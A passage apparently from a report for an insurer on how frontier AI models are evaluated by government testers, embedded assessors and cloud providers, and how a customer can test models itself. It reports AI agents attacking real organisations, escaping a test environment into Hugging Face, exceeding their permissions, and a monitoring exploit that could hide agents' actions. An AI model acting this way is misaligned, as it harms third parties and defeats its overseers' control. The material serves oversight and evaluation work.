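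AISI had also seen agents attack real targets in its own testing. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. Astra wasn't responsible for any of them, but they show that this behaviour isn't confined to simulations and that outside testers who switch off safeguards run some of the same risks as developers.

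AISI published its report on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI's launch-day system card had already summarized the main findings, including the 60 runs, but not the unfavorable comparison with Sol, which AISI may not have finished by then. OpenAI therefore knew that Astra sometimes carried out these attacks, and released it with safeguards designed to block them. OpenAI's decision may have been reasonable, but it shows that an alarming result from a government tester doesn't necessarily stop a release.

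AISI's other tests supported OpenAI's admission that Astra is harder to monitor. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems at a difficulty that AISI rates at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning has less to read when the model can do more without writing it out. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

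The results for GPT-6.2 Astra also came after launch. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The network had no planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

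By then the model had been on sale for two weeks, although OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). AISI had expected the test to remain difficult for much longer. It had again switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders watched the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it urged organisations to reassess their risks. An insurer therefore has reason to review its own defences even if it never buys an OpenAI model.

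### Assessors inside the developer

Evaluators can learn little from a finished model about how its developer trained it or whether the internal alarms worked. In early 2026, several developers gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of at each release, which makes sense because internal use creates risks before a model is released.

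METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, went further in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI supplied the researchers' devices and had someone accompany them on site. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get around security limits and act with their users' full permissions.

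Testing the model's answers would have been very unlikely to reveal either flaw. The evaluators examined the monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July, so the exploit may well have been available when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face earlier that month, although that doesn't mean the agents used it.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

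The November agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are more ambitious. The table draws on the terms that thezvi quotes and on ITPro.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI approves the employees it can speak to |
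| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, samples of the model's work and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, for six weeks | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's own tools | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

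Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. This resembles a review of a safety case, because Apollo can look for evidence against each claim. But the agreement limits Apollo to particular models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

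Access to employees is particularly contentious. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could easily discourage employees from reporting awkward facts. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

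thezvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticized the terms, arguing that they make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. They have an obvious grievance, but they also worked closely on an earlier METR investigation and know how such arrangements operate in practice.

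Published accounts of the agreements don't describe any rules on conflicts of interest. Such rules would be useful for Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in favor of its independence. The accounts also don't name anyone who would settle a dispute. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can put some public pressure on OpenAI by disclosing the refusal and explaining how it limits the conclusions.

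These assessments may improve OpenAI's safeguards, but very little of the work directly examines release decisions. Transluce plans to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with information about how test results affect those decisions. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

Anthropic was the first to pledge embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman made his promise in response. The terms of Anthropic's program don't seem to be public in as much detail as Apollo's, so it is too early to tell whether Anthropic will give outsiders better access than OpenAI does.

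Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories promised internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. ITPro reported that OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. These assessments probably fulfil only part of the promise, because an auditor would normally check whether a company had followed its rules, while these assessors mostly study models and tests.

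### Scores for published policies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they give quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so readers can find the exact judgement they disagree with.

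Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", which is the overall score a framework would get if it matched the highest score any developer achieved on each criterion. For the twelve frameworks, the ceiling was 51%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
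| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

A developer could improve a lot in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, by copying its peers. Even a developer that adopted every best practice would score only 28% in risk analysis and evaluation, because nobody has written down much of what Stelling and colleagues looked for. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which fits the general absence of numerical limits.

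Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving an internal audit team, and only Anthropic documented a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. These governance scores are harder to excuse because other industries already have examples of both that developers could follow.

The scoring method has weaknesses. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, so a reader who rejects that proposal has reason to doubt the scores. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also acknowledge that scoring requires subjective judgement and that they assess whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A gap of a few percentage points between two companies therefore doesn't mean much.

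These scores measure a company's written policy, and its conduct could be better or worse. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine its monitoring system and paused some of its training in 2026, but neither action would raise a score for its April 2025 policy. Another developer could get a high score by promising an independent audit of every release, even if it never hired an auditor.

California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, which could give developers a reason to write weaker policies. A cautious lawyer might recommend replacing "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing", and the score would fall even if the company behaved as before. Stelling and colleagues found similar discretionary wording in most of the frameworks, and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Tracking changes like these is probably the best use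 of the scores, but they need regular updates, since Anthropic replaced its policy about two months after the study first appeared.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators and asks companies about their practices as well as reviewing their written policies. In its July 2025 edition, OpenAI answered by describing the access it gave testers of o3. Such answers come closer than written policies to showing what a company does, but they are still the company's own account. That edition also predates the incidents and changes of 2026.

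### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its testing adequately and misled the public about how safe it was. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping their test environment before the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

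OpenAI says California's lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a fuller reply in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company cites the technical and independent reports it has published since the hack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions or goals.

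OpenAI is right that the problem isn't unique to it. Anthropic has disclosed that its models gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing, and an Anthropic model took most of the harmful actions in AISI's incident. But this doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. A court would have to compare the company's public assurances with its conduct to decide that, and neither the policy scores nor the embedded assessments make that comparison.

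The complaint's figure of more than 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office how often it had lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* makes clear that these are self-reported incidents, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. In October, Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which the voluntary evaluators have no power to issue.

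California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant, although the state may count violations differently. California also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter far more to the company. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

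## What cloud providers check before they offer a model

Unlike the outside evaluators, a cloud provider can refuse to sell a model on its platform, so it would be a real second check on the developer if it examined models closely before listing them.

A provider can scan a model's files for malicious code, test whether the model behaves safely, measure how well it does business tasks, and settle the legal and data terms of the sale. None of these checks can replace another. A model whose files contain no malware can still summarize an insurance claim incorrectly, and a contract that protects the insurer's data does not ensure that the model can read a plumber's invoice.

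### Security scans

Microsoft, which offers models through Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry), seems to publish the most detail about its checks of any cloud provider. It runs four security scans on its "highest-visibility models" before release. The scans check for malicious code hidden in a model's files, security flaws (including previously unknown ones that affect AI models), backdoors such as code that makes unexpected network calls, and tampering or corruption in the model's layers and weights. A model's page in the catalogue shows whether Microsoft has scanned it.

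Microsoft went further with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that attracted a lot of attention. Before Microsoft offered the model, experts examined its source code and red teams attacked it. The catalogue had no label for this deeper inspection, so a customer couldn't tell from the page which models had received it.

The scans are most useful for open models, whose weights anyone can download, alter and upload again. They are much less useful for catching the faults that would worry an insurer, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its permissions. Astra would probably have passed all four scans, because the problem was in its behavior. Microsoft warns that no scan can catch everything, and says that an organization's trust in a model should depend above all on its trust in the provider.

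Microsoft also argues that a model in a virtual machine is ordinary software with no special power to break out. It apparently wrote this around R1's release in early 2025, well before OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. But those agents could use tools, and a model that only sends text back to the insurer has far fewer ways to cause damage. The danger therefore depends largely on which tools the insurer connects.

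### Which models Microsoft evaluates for safety

Microsoft says it has evaluated the safety of the models Azure sells directly, using its Responsible AI standards, which are its internal rules for AI products. All other models, including Anthropic's, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

| Models | How Azure customers buy them | Microsoft's safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT models | From Microsoft, under its product terms | Yes |
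| xAI's Grok | From Microsoft, with xAI's usage policy added | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude | As a partner's product, through an Azure account | No, as of April 2026 |

These groups reflect commercial arrangements and aren't a safety ranking. Claude is in the group that Microsoft hasn't evaluated, even though Anthropic's safety framework scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' comparison. Grok is in the other group because Microsoft sells it directly. Neowin's *Microsoft brings xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini models to Azure* reported that Microsoft hosts and bills for Grok 3 itself.

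Microsoft has since made Claude generally available in Foundry, and may have changed its practice then. Its announcement covers billing, access controls and the regions where Azure processes data, but mentions no safety evaluation by Microsoft. According to Microsoft, Anthropic operates Claude on Azure's hardware and processes the customer's data. This is an important exception to the assurance on Microsoft's older security page that model providers have no access to what customers run on Azure. An insurer that relied on the older page could misunderstand who handles its medical reports.

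### What the safety evaluation involves

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* says that the company's review and red-teaming in 2024 covered every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service. This is good evidence that Microsoft did its own checks on OpenAI's models that year, but it doesn't show how thoroughly Microsoft tested each one.

The next year's figures are larger but harder to interpret. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026. In a typical review, employees answer a short set of factual questions about the product, and an automated system then sends them the requirements that apply. Central teams further test high-impact technologies, including the more capable general-purpose models.

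Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, or roughly one for every 25 reviews, though the two periods only partly overlap. Most reviews must therefore have relied on other evidence, such as the product team's own assessment. The report's detailed examples of model reviews concern Microsoft's own models, such as the image generator MAI-Image-2. The totals don't show how many reviews covered another company's model or how often a review stopped a listing.

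Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026, which shares its name with OpenAI's, sets out a separate procedure for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Microsoft first uses benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering to find models that might be dangerous, then tests those models more thoroughly. It pauses development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

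This procedure applies to Microsoft's most advanced models. It also applies to another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Offering Astra or Claude unchanged wouldn't meet this condition because it involves no fine-tuning.

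The framework also covers any model within the scope of frontier AI laws. Read literally, this would include Astra, but Microsoft probably means models for which Microsoft itself has legal duties. If so, it could list the most capable model available without running its own catastrophic-risk procedure on it. This is defensible if the developer has already assessed those risks well, but then Microsoft's listing adds little independent evidence about them.

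Microsoft also now describes its evaluation more cautiously. In July 2025, Microsoft promised in *Explore Azure AI Foundry Models* "extensive performance benchmarking and validation" and adherence to the Responsible AI standards for models sold directly by Azure. By April 2026, the corresponding page no longer mentioned performance benchmarking, and Microsoft described the models as subject to an internal review based on those standards. A model can undergo such a review without meeting the standards in full. Customers can no longer cite the page as a promise that someone has checked a model's performance, though the change doesn't show that Microsoft tests less than before.

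### How Microsoft handled Grok 4

The clearest sign that a cloud provider's review can affect a listing is Microsoft's handling of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That month, Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* described a cautious preview on Azure and called a wider release unlikely soon.

Microsoft eventually offered the model more widely. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft and xAI Bring Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft and xAI said they had spent the previous month on responsible AI evaluations. Microsoft also turned on its content filter by default. Digital Watch's *Microsoft brings Grok AI to Azure* notes that Grok on Azure has stricter content controls than the models available directly from xAI.

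Microsoft therefore seems to have done more than rely on xAI's decision to release the model. But xAI took part in the evaluations, so they weren't fully independent. A buyer would also need the results and the pass mark to know what Microsoft had accepted. Some of the added protection comes from the filter, which customers can switch off. An insurer that switched it off would be using something closer to xAI's own version of the model.

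The case may also be unusual because Grok's faults were already notorious, which gave Microsoft an obvious reason to be careful and specific problems to look for. It is less clear whether the same process would find a fault that both the developer and the public had missed.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft once had a more direct role in OpenAI's decisions through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies set up to review OpenAI's models before deployment. A cloud provider with a seat on such a board could raise objections before customers have the model, which is much more useful than discovering a problem afterward.

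It isn't publicly clear whether the board still exists or, if it does, whether it could stop a release. Microsoft and OpenAI have renegotiated their partnership twice since October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel would verify any claim by OpenAI that it has achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Verifying such a claim is a different job from deciding whether an ordinary release is safe, so the panel doesn't replace the board.

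The 2025 terms also extended Microsoft's intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. These rights might let Microsoft examine OpenAI's models more easily than AWS can, but they don't require Microsoft to test them.

A joint board with the power to veto releases made more sense when Azure had exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, before April 2026. If Microsoft could still veto a release, it could delay a product sold by its competitors, AWS and Google. OpenAI would have good reason to resist that, even if Microsoft's objections were sincere. An insurer shouldn't count the board as a safeguard unless one of the companies explains what it now does.

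### AWS and Google Cloud

Amazon (2026) has announced OpenAI's models on Bedrock with details of prices, data handling and access controls. For example, it describes hardware that prevents its own operators from reading customers' data. Amazon doesn't describe any tests AWS ran before listing the models in these announcements, though AWS may run tests it doesn't announce.

Amazon examines models for its own use. Its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, told the Observer that the company looks at "each major model and release in depth" and matches models to its tasks. He was explaining how Amazon uses AI to detect and respond to security threats, and he didn't say that a model must pass this examination before AWS sells it. AWS's security teams also use two of OpenAI's restricted cyber models to find and fix flaws. Their experience is useful to a customer with similar security work, but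 an insurer would learn very little from it about how the models handle claim forms.

In October 2026, Google Cloud opened a private preview of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to selected business customers. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* covers invoicing, discounts and data protections, but mentions no test by Google. Google positions Astra for demanding work and Luna for everyday tasks that need fast answers. Customers have to find out how well each model does their own tasks.

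We found no published tests by AWS or Google of another company's model on tasks relevant to customers, so the insurer has no results from either provider to compare with its own and no pass mark to adopt or criticize.

| Kind of check | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the model's files | Four scans for its highest-visibility models | No scan described in its OpenAI announcements | No scan described at the preview |
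| Safety | Evaluates models that Azure sells directly | No evaluation described in its OpenAI announcements | No evaluation described at the preview |
| Business tasks | Publishes benchmark results for some models | No published test of a partner's model has come to light | No published test of a partner's model has come to light |
| Data terms for OpenAI models | Doesn't share customers' content with OpenAI | Customers needn't share data with OpenAI | Customers' data stays within set boundaries |

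### What Microsoft's rankings measure

Microsoft also ranks some of the models it offers by safety. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) introduced the rankings, which are meant to help customers choose a model. The announcement doesn't set a minimum score for listing a model.

The main safety ranking uses HarmBench, a public benchmark of prompts that try to get harmful responses from a model. Microsoft calculates an attack success rate:

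attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks attempted

A lower rate is better. The prompts cover seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm.

An overall failure rate can hide a serious weakness. If a test has seven categories with the same number of prompts in each, a model that fails on 2% of the prompts in every category has the same overall rate as a model that fails on 14% of the weapons prompts and none of the others. Most buyers would consider the second model more dangerous. Microsoft publishes separate rankings for standard harmful requests, requests that depend on context, and copyright, but these groups are still broad.

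Two other benchmarks measure what a model can recognize or knows, rather than how often it causes harm. Toxigen tests whether a model can recognize hateful statements about 13 minority groups, including implicitly hateful ones. A model that recognizes these statements well could still write them when asked. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests knowledge of sensitive subjects in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A higher score means that a model knows more that could be dangerous, so a buyer would be wrong to assume that the top-scoring model is the safest.

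Microsoft also plots safety against quality. A customer can look for the safest model at a given level of quality, or the highest-quality model that meets a chosen safety limit. The comparison helps expose a model that does well on HarmBench simply by refusing everything, because such a model should score badly on quality. But Liu's announcement doesn't name the quality benchmarks, and a model that is good at mathematics may be poor at comparing a repair bill with a policy.

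Liu acknowledges that no single open benchmark covers all of model safety. Many benchmarks are also saturated, meaning the best models score too similarly to be told apart, and some don't clearly define the risk they are supposed to measure. Liu still considers HarmBench useful for showing broad trends.

These rankings seem a fair way to rule out a model that readily helps with crimes. But they don't measure whether an agent stays within its permissions, or whether a claims assistant invents a policy exclusion or obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice. An insurer could use the rankings to drop a few bad candidates, but not to choose among the good ones.

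### Launch dates and listing dates

OpenAI's models have reached other clouds quickly since Azure lost its exclusive rights.

| Model | OpenAI's release | Cloud listing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Public launch on 9 July 2026 | General availability on Bedrock, 9 July | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rollout began on 3 September | General availability on Bedrock, 8 September | 5 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rollout began on 3 September | Private preview on Google Cloud, October | At least 4 weeks |
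| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Bedrock, for eligible customers, December | At least 26 days |

These gaps don't measure how long a provider tested a model. AWS could have received GPT-5.6 or Astra before the public did and tested it then. Google could have spent most of its four weeks negotiating a contract or finding enough computing capacity. Even a late listing doesn't show that the provider tested the model at all.

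Contracts also affect when a cloud provider can offer a model. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI's products would ship first on Azure, with an exception. But GPT-5.6 was available to all Bedrock customers on the day of its public launch, so any head start for Azure's ordinary customers must have been less than a day.

If AWS had no early access, the dates left it five days to assess Astra. Three days with the model weren't enough for Apollo Research to reach firm conclusions about its alignment. AWS has far more money and staff than Apollo, but it would still have struggled to learn much about rare failures in five days. To show that it had done a serious review, a provider would have to disclose when it first got the model and what it tested.

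### Developers' limits on cloud platforms

Some of the strictest controls on a cloud platform come from the developer. In August 2026, AWS began offering Daybreak Blue alongside Daybreak Red, which gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model OpenAI trained for cybersecurity. Only eligible customers can use either Daybreak offering, and AWS tells customers to contact OpenAI or their AWS account team to enrol.

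Amazon says both products are designed so that nobody can access customers' prompts or the models' answers. Security teams need this confidentiality because their prompts may describe flaws they haven't fixed yet. It also makes choosing who can use the products more important, since nobody can read the prompts later to see what an approved customer is doing.

Anthropic offers one underlying model as two products, which The Observer reports have different capabilities and access terms. AWS added Claude Fable 5.2 to Bedrock on 9 November, but customers can get Mythos 5.2 only through Anthropic's verification programs. An insurer that reads about Mythos's hacking skills therefore can't assume that Fable has them, and a security company that needs those skills can't get them just by opening an AWS account.

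EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that from 20 November, services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models need OpenAI's approval. These include model routers, which send each request to one of several models, and AI gateways, which give users a single point of access to several models. Approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and deal with the problems they find.

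A company that builds a model into its own app doesn't need approval for that reason alone. The insurer's claims assistant should be exempt because claims handlers use it only for claims. If the insurer let independent brokers send any request to Astra through its account, the insurer would look much more like a gateway and might need approval. OpenAI's other usage rules apply in both cases. The same update also covers human review in high-stakes settings, so the insurer should read it before letting an assistant reject a claim.

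OpenAI introduced the rule to keep safeguards consistent wherever people use its models. Without it, someone OpenAI had banned might get the same model from a less careful reseller. Under the rule, OpenAI checks the reseller, though a customer might have expected the reverse. The rule doesn't test whether OpenAI's original judgement about the model was right.

### What the contracts leave to customers

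Microsoft tells customers to run their own risk and safety evaluations on every model, including those it has evaluated itself. Its contracts also leave customers with a lot of responsibility, even when Microsoft is the seller.

The terms vary by developer. Microsoft's model-specific terms let xAI enforce its usage policy directly against customers who use Grok. Customers who use certain Llama models must compensate Meta for third-party claims that arise from that use. Companies based mainly in the European Union can't use Foundry to access any Llama model that handles both text and images. A French insurer that wanted its assistant to read photographs of damage would have to choose another model, even if Llama did well on its tests.

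The terms for Mistral's models disclaim any warranty that the outputs will be accurate, reliable or suitable for the customer's needs. Mistral does promise to cover certain intellectual property claims, such as allegations that its product infringes a patent. That protection is valuable, but it wouldn't help an insurer that underpaid a thousand customers because the model misread their policies.

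Mistral's terms also forbid vulnerability testing, penetration testing and "similar testing" of its products, which is in tension with Microsoft's advice to evaluate every model. An insurer could presumably check whether the model summarizes old claims correctly. It is less clear whether the insurer could hide malicious instructions in a test invoice to see if the model obeys them, though this would be one of its most useful safety tests. The insurer should get written permission before it starts.

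Terms like these are common in software contracts and don't show that a provider thinks its models are unsafe. But they reduce what the provider loses when a model fails at a customer's task, so the provider has less reason to pay for thorough tests of such tasks.

### Fast listing and customers' trust

Cloud providers make money when customers use new models, and delays have become more costly since Azure lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. When Azure was the only cloud that sold them, Microsoft could spend an extra month on a review without losing sales to AWS. Now a customer who doesn't want to wait can get the same model from a rival. AWS sold $46 billion of cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, up 39.3% from a year earlier, so it has a lot to gain from keeping its catalogue up to date.

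Amazon has publicly expressed both caution and impatience. The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards* reports that in September Amazon wanted models released only when they were "ready and safe to use", but didn't join the calls for a slowdown. Schmidt told the Observer that the industry and Western allies should "not overly constrain model production". Moore's *Get the foundation right* (2026) reports that in November AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI.

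Garman also thinks an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and often fewer. This is sensible, because it would limit the damage from a model that AWS had misjudged. It also suits AWS commercially, because AWS sells tools for controlling agents and customers can use them without delaying a model's listing.

Providers also have reason to be careful because banks, hospitals and insurers buy cloud services partly out of trust that the provider can handle sensitive work. A scandal over one model could make them doubt the whole platform. Microsoft's handling of Grok 4 is consistent with this. The incentive is strongest for publicly embarrassing failures, such as a model praising Hitler. It is much weaker for a model that misreads one invoice in fifty, because each customer would discover the problem separately and might blame its own setup.

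Microsoft documents its security scans and safety reviews in more detail than its tests of business tasks. Part of the reason may be that malware in a model could threaten many customers and Microsoft's own systems, while a bad summary of an insurance claim mostly hurts the insurer. A provider that sells competing models also has little to gain from announcing that one of them does a common task badly.

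Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told the Observer that customers of any major cloud provider should think about independent assurance. If one company supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs an agent and the controls on that agent, customers need some way to test whether the controls work. This concern applies even if the provider reviews models thoroughly, because customers would still be relying on it to judge its own controls.

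## How a customer tests a model on its own tasks

Nobody seems to have published a test of frontier models on insurance claims, so the insurer has to build one, and its claims handlers will spend weeks grading the results. Before starting, the insurer should ask whether public benchmark scores would lead it to choose the same model without that work.

### How well public scores predict private results

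*Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that a benchmark score is meaningful only if it accurately predicts performance on related real tasks, and that scores rarely do. Later experiments support a milder conclusion.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this directly. Researchers at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, compared 39 models on German-language tasks from public administration. They ranked the models once on public datasets alone and once with their own unpublished datasets added. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.914 for summarization and 0.877 for question answering. Even so, 12 of the 39 models moved at least five places in summarization, and 16 did in question answering. Only six of the top ten models for question answering were the same in both rankings.

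Both rankings use the public data, so a ranking on the unpublished data alone would probably have agreed less. But some of the changes in rank are noise. The best model at question answering was statistically indistinguishable from 15 others, and models that close can easily swap places.

Public scores can also mislead when developers or customers tune a system to them. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for AI agents that do industrial maintenance work. Teams used a public leaderboard to improve their entries, and the organizers then scored the best ones on hidden tasks. In planning, the average score fell from 54.0 to 42.7, and the correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 across 20 entries. In execution, it was −0.13 across 13 entries. With so few entries, the true correlation in execution could be anywhere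 from about −0.6 to 0.5, which is too wide a range to support the organizers' conclusion that public execution scores don't help predict hidden performance.

*GIM* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.97 between scores on public and private questions from the same benchmark, across 47 model configurations. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorized the public questions, but a customer can infer little from it about how they would perform on a different job.

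In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), Roig tested 35 model configurations on 170,000 items involving files, spreadsheets and databases. He reports that traditional benchmark rankings predicted the results poorly, and that newer Llama and Qwen models didn't always beat older ones. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which created the benchmark, and he generated the tasks artificially. Almost all the models had open weights, so the results may not apply to Astra or Claude. In *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025), researchers at the software company Atlassian used real company material to test six models on 14 kinds of task, and found critical gaps in how the models handled company-specific content.

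The insurer can therefore use public scores to narrow dozens of models to two or three, but it needs to test those on its own claims to choose among them.

### Choosing the claims

The insurer draws 400 claims at random from the past year rather than letting staff pick them, because people remember unusual claims better than ordinary ones. It keeps the blurred photographs and badly scanned invoices, since the assistant will have to read those too. These private files are unlikely to be in a model's training data, which is an advantage over a public benchmark.

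A random sample of 400 claims will often miss rare ones. If one claim in 1,000 involves a serious injury, there is a 67% chance that the sample includes none. The insurer therefore adds a set of perhaps 50 rare or costly claims, such as suspected frauds and invoices with a hidden instruction to approve payment. It reports the results for this set separately, because combining them with the random sample's results would distort the average.

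It also needs correct answers. An experienced colleague should check each original handler's summary against the documents before the insurer uses it as an answer, because handlers make mistakes. Claims where a court or ombudsman later overturned the insurer's decision are especially useful, because the insurer knows what its staff missed.

Finally, the insurer should set aside more claims, unused, until it has finished adjusting the assistant's instructions. If it adjusts the instructions until the assistant does well on the same 400 claims, it will repeat the maintenance contest's problem on a smaller scale.

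### Writing the pass criteria

The insurer needs criteria that two handlers would apply in the same way, because handlers who agree that a summary should be "good" can still grade it differently. For the claims assistant, the criteria might require that every amount and date match the documents, that the summary include every relevant policy exclusion and invent none, and that the list of missing documents be complete. A summary must meet all the criteria to pass, but it doesn't fail for an awkward sentence.

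Giving partial credit would be a mistake when testing a model on summaries of insurance claims. A summary with nine of ten facts right would score 90%, even if the error was in the amount the insurer owed.

### Choosing the graders

Microsoft recommends using code for rule-based checks, such as formats and keywords, and a model for subjective ones, such as tone. Code can compare the amounts in a summary with the answer key at almost no cost and with the same result every time, but it can't easily check whether the summary describes a disagreement fairly.

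Claims handlers can grade the summaries, but their time is expensive. If each summary takes ten minutes, grading 400 from each of two models takes about 133 hours. Many companies therefore use another AI model, often called an LLM judge, to do the grading. The insurer could sensibly use code to check amounts and dates, handlers to grade the riskiest claims, and an LLM judge for the rest.

### Checking the graders against people

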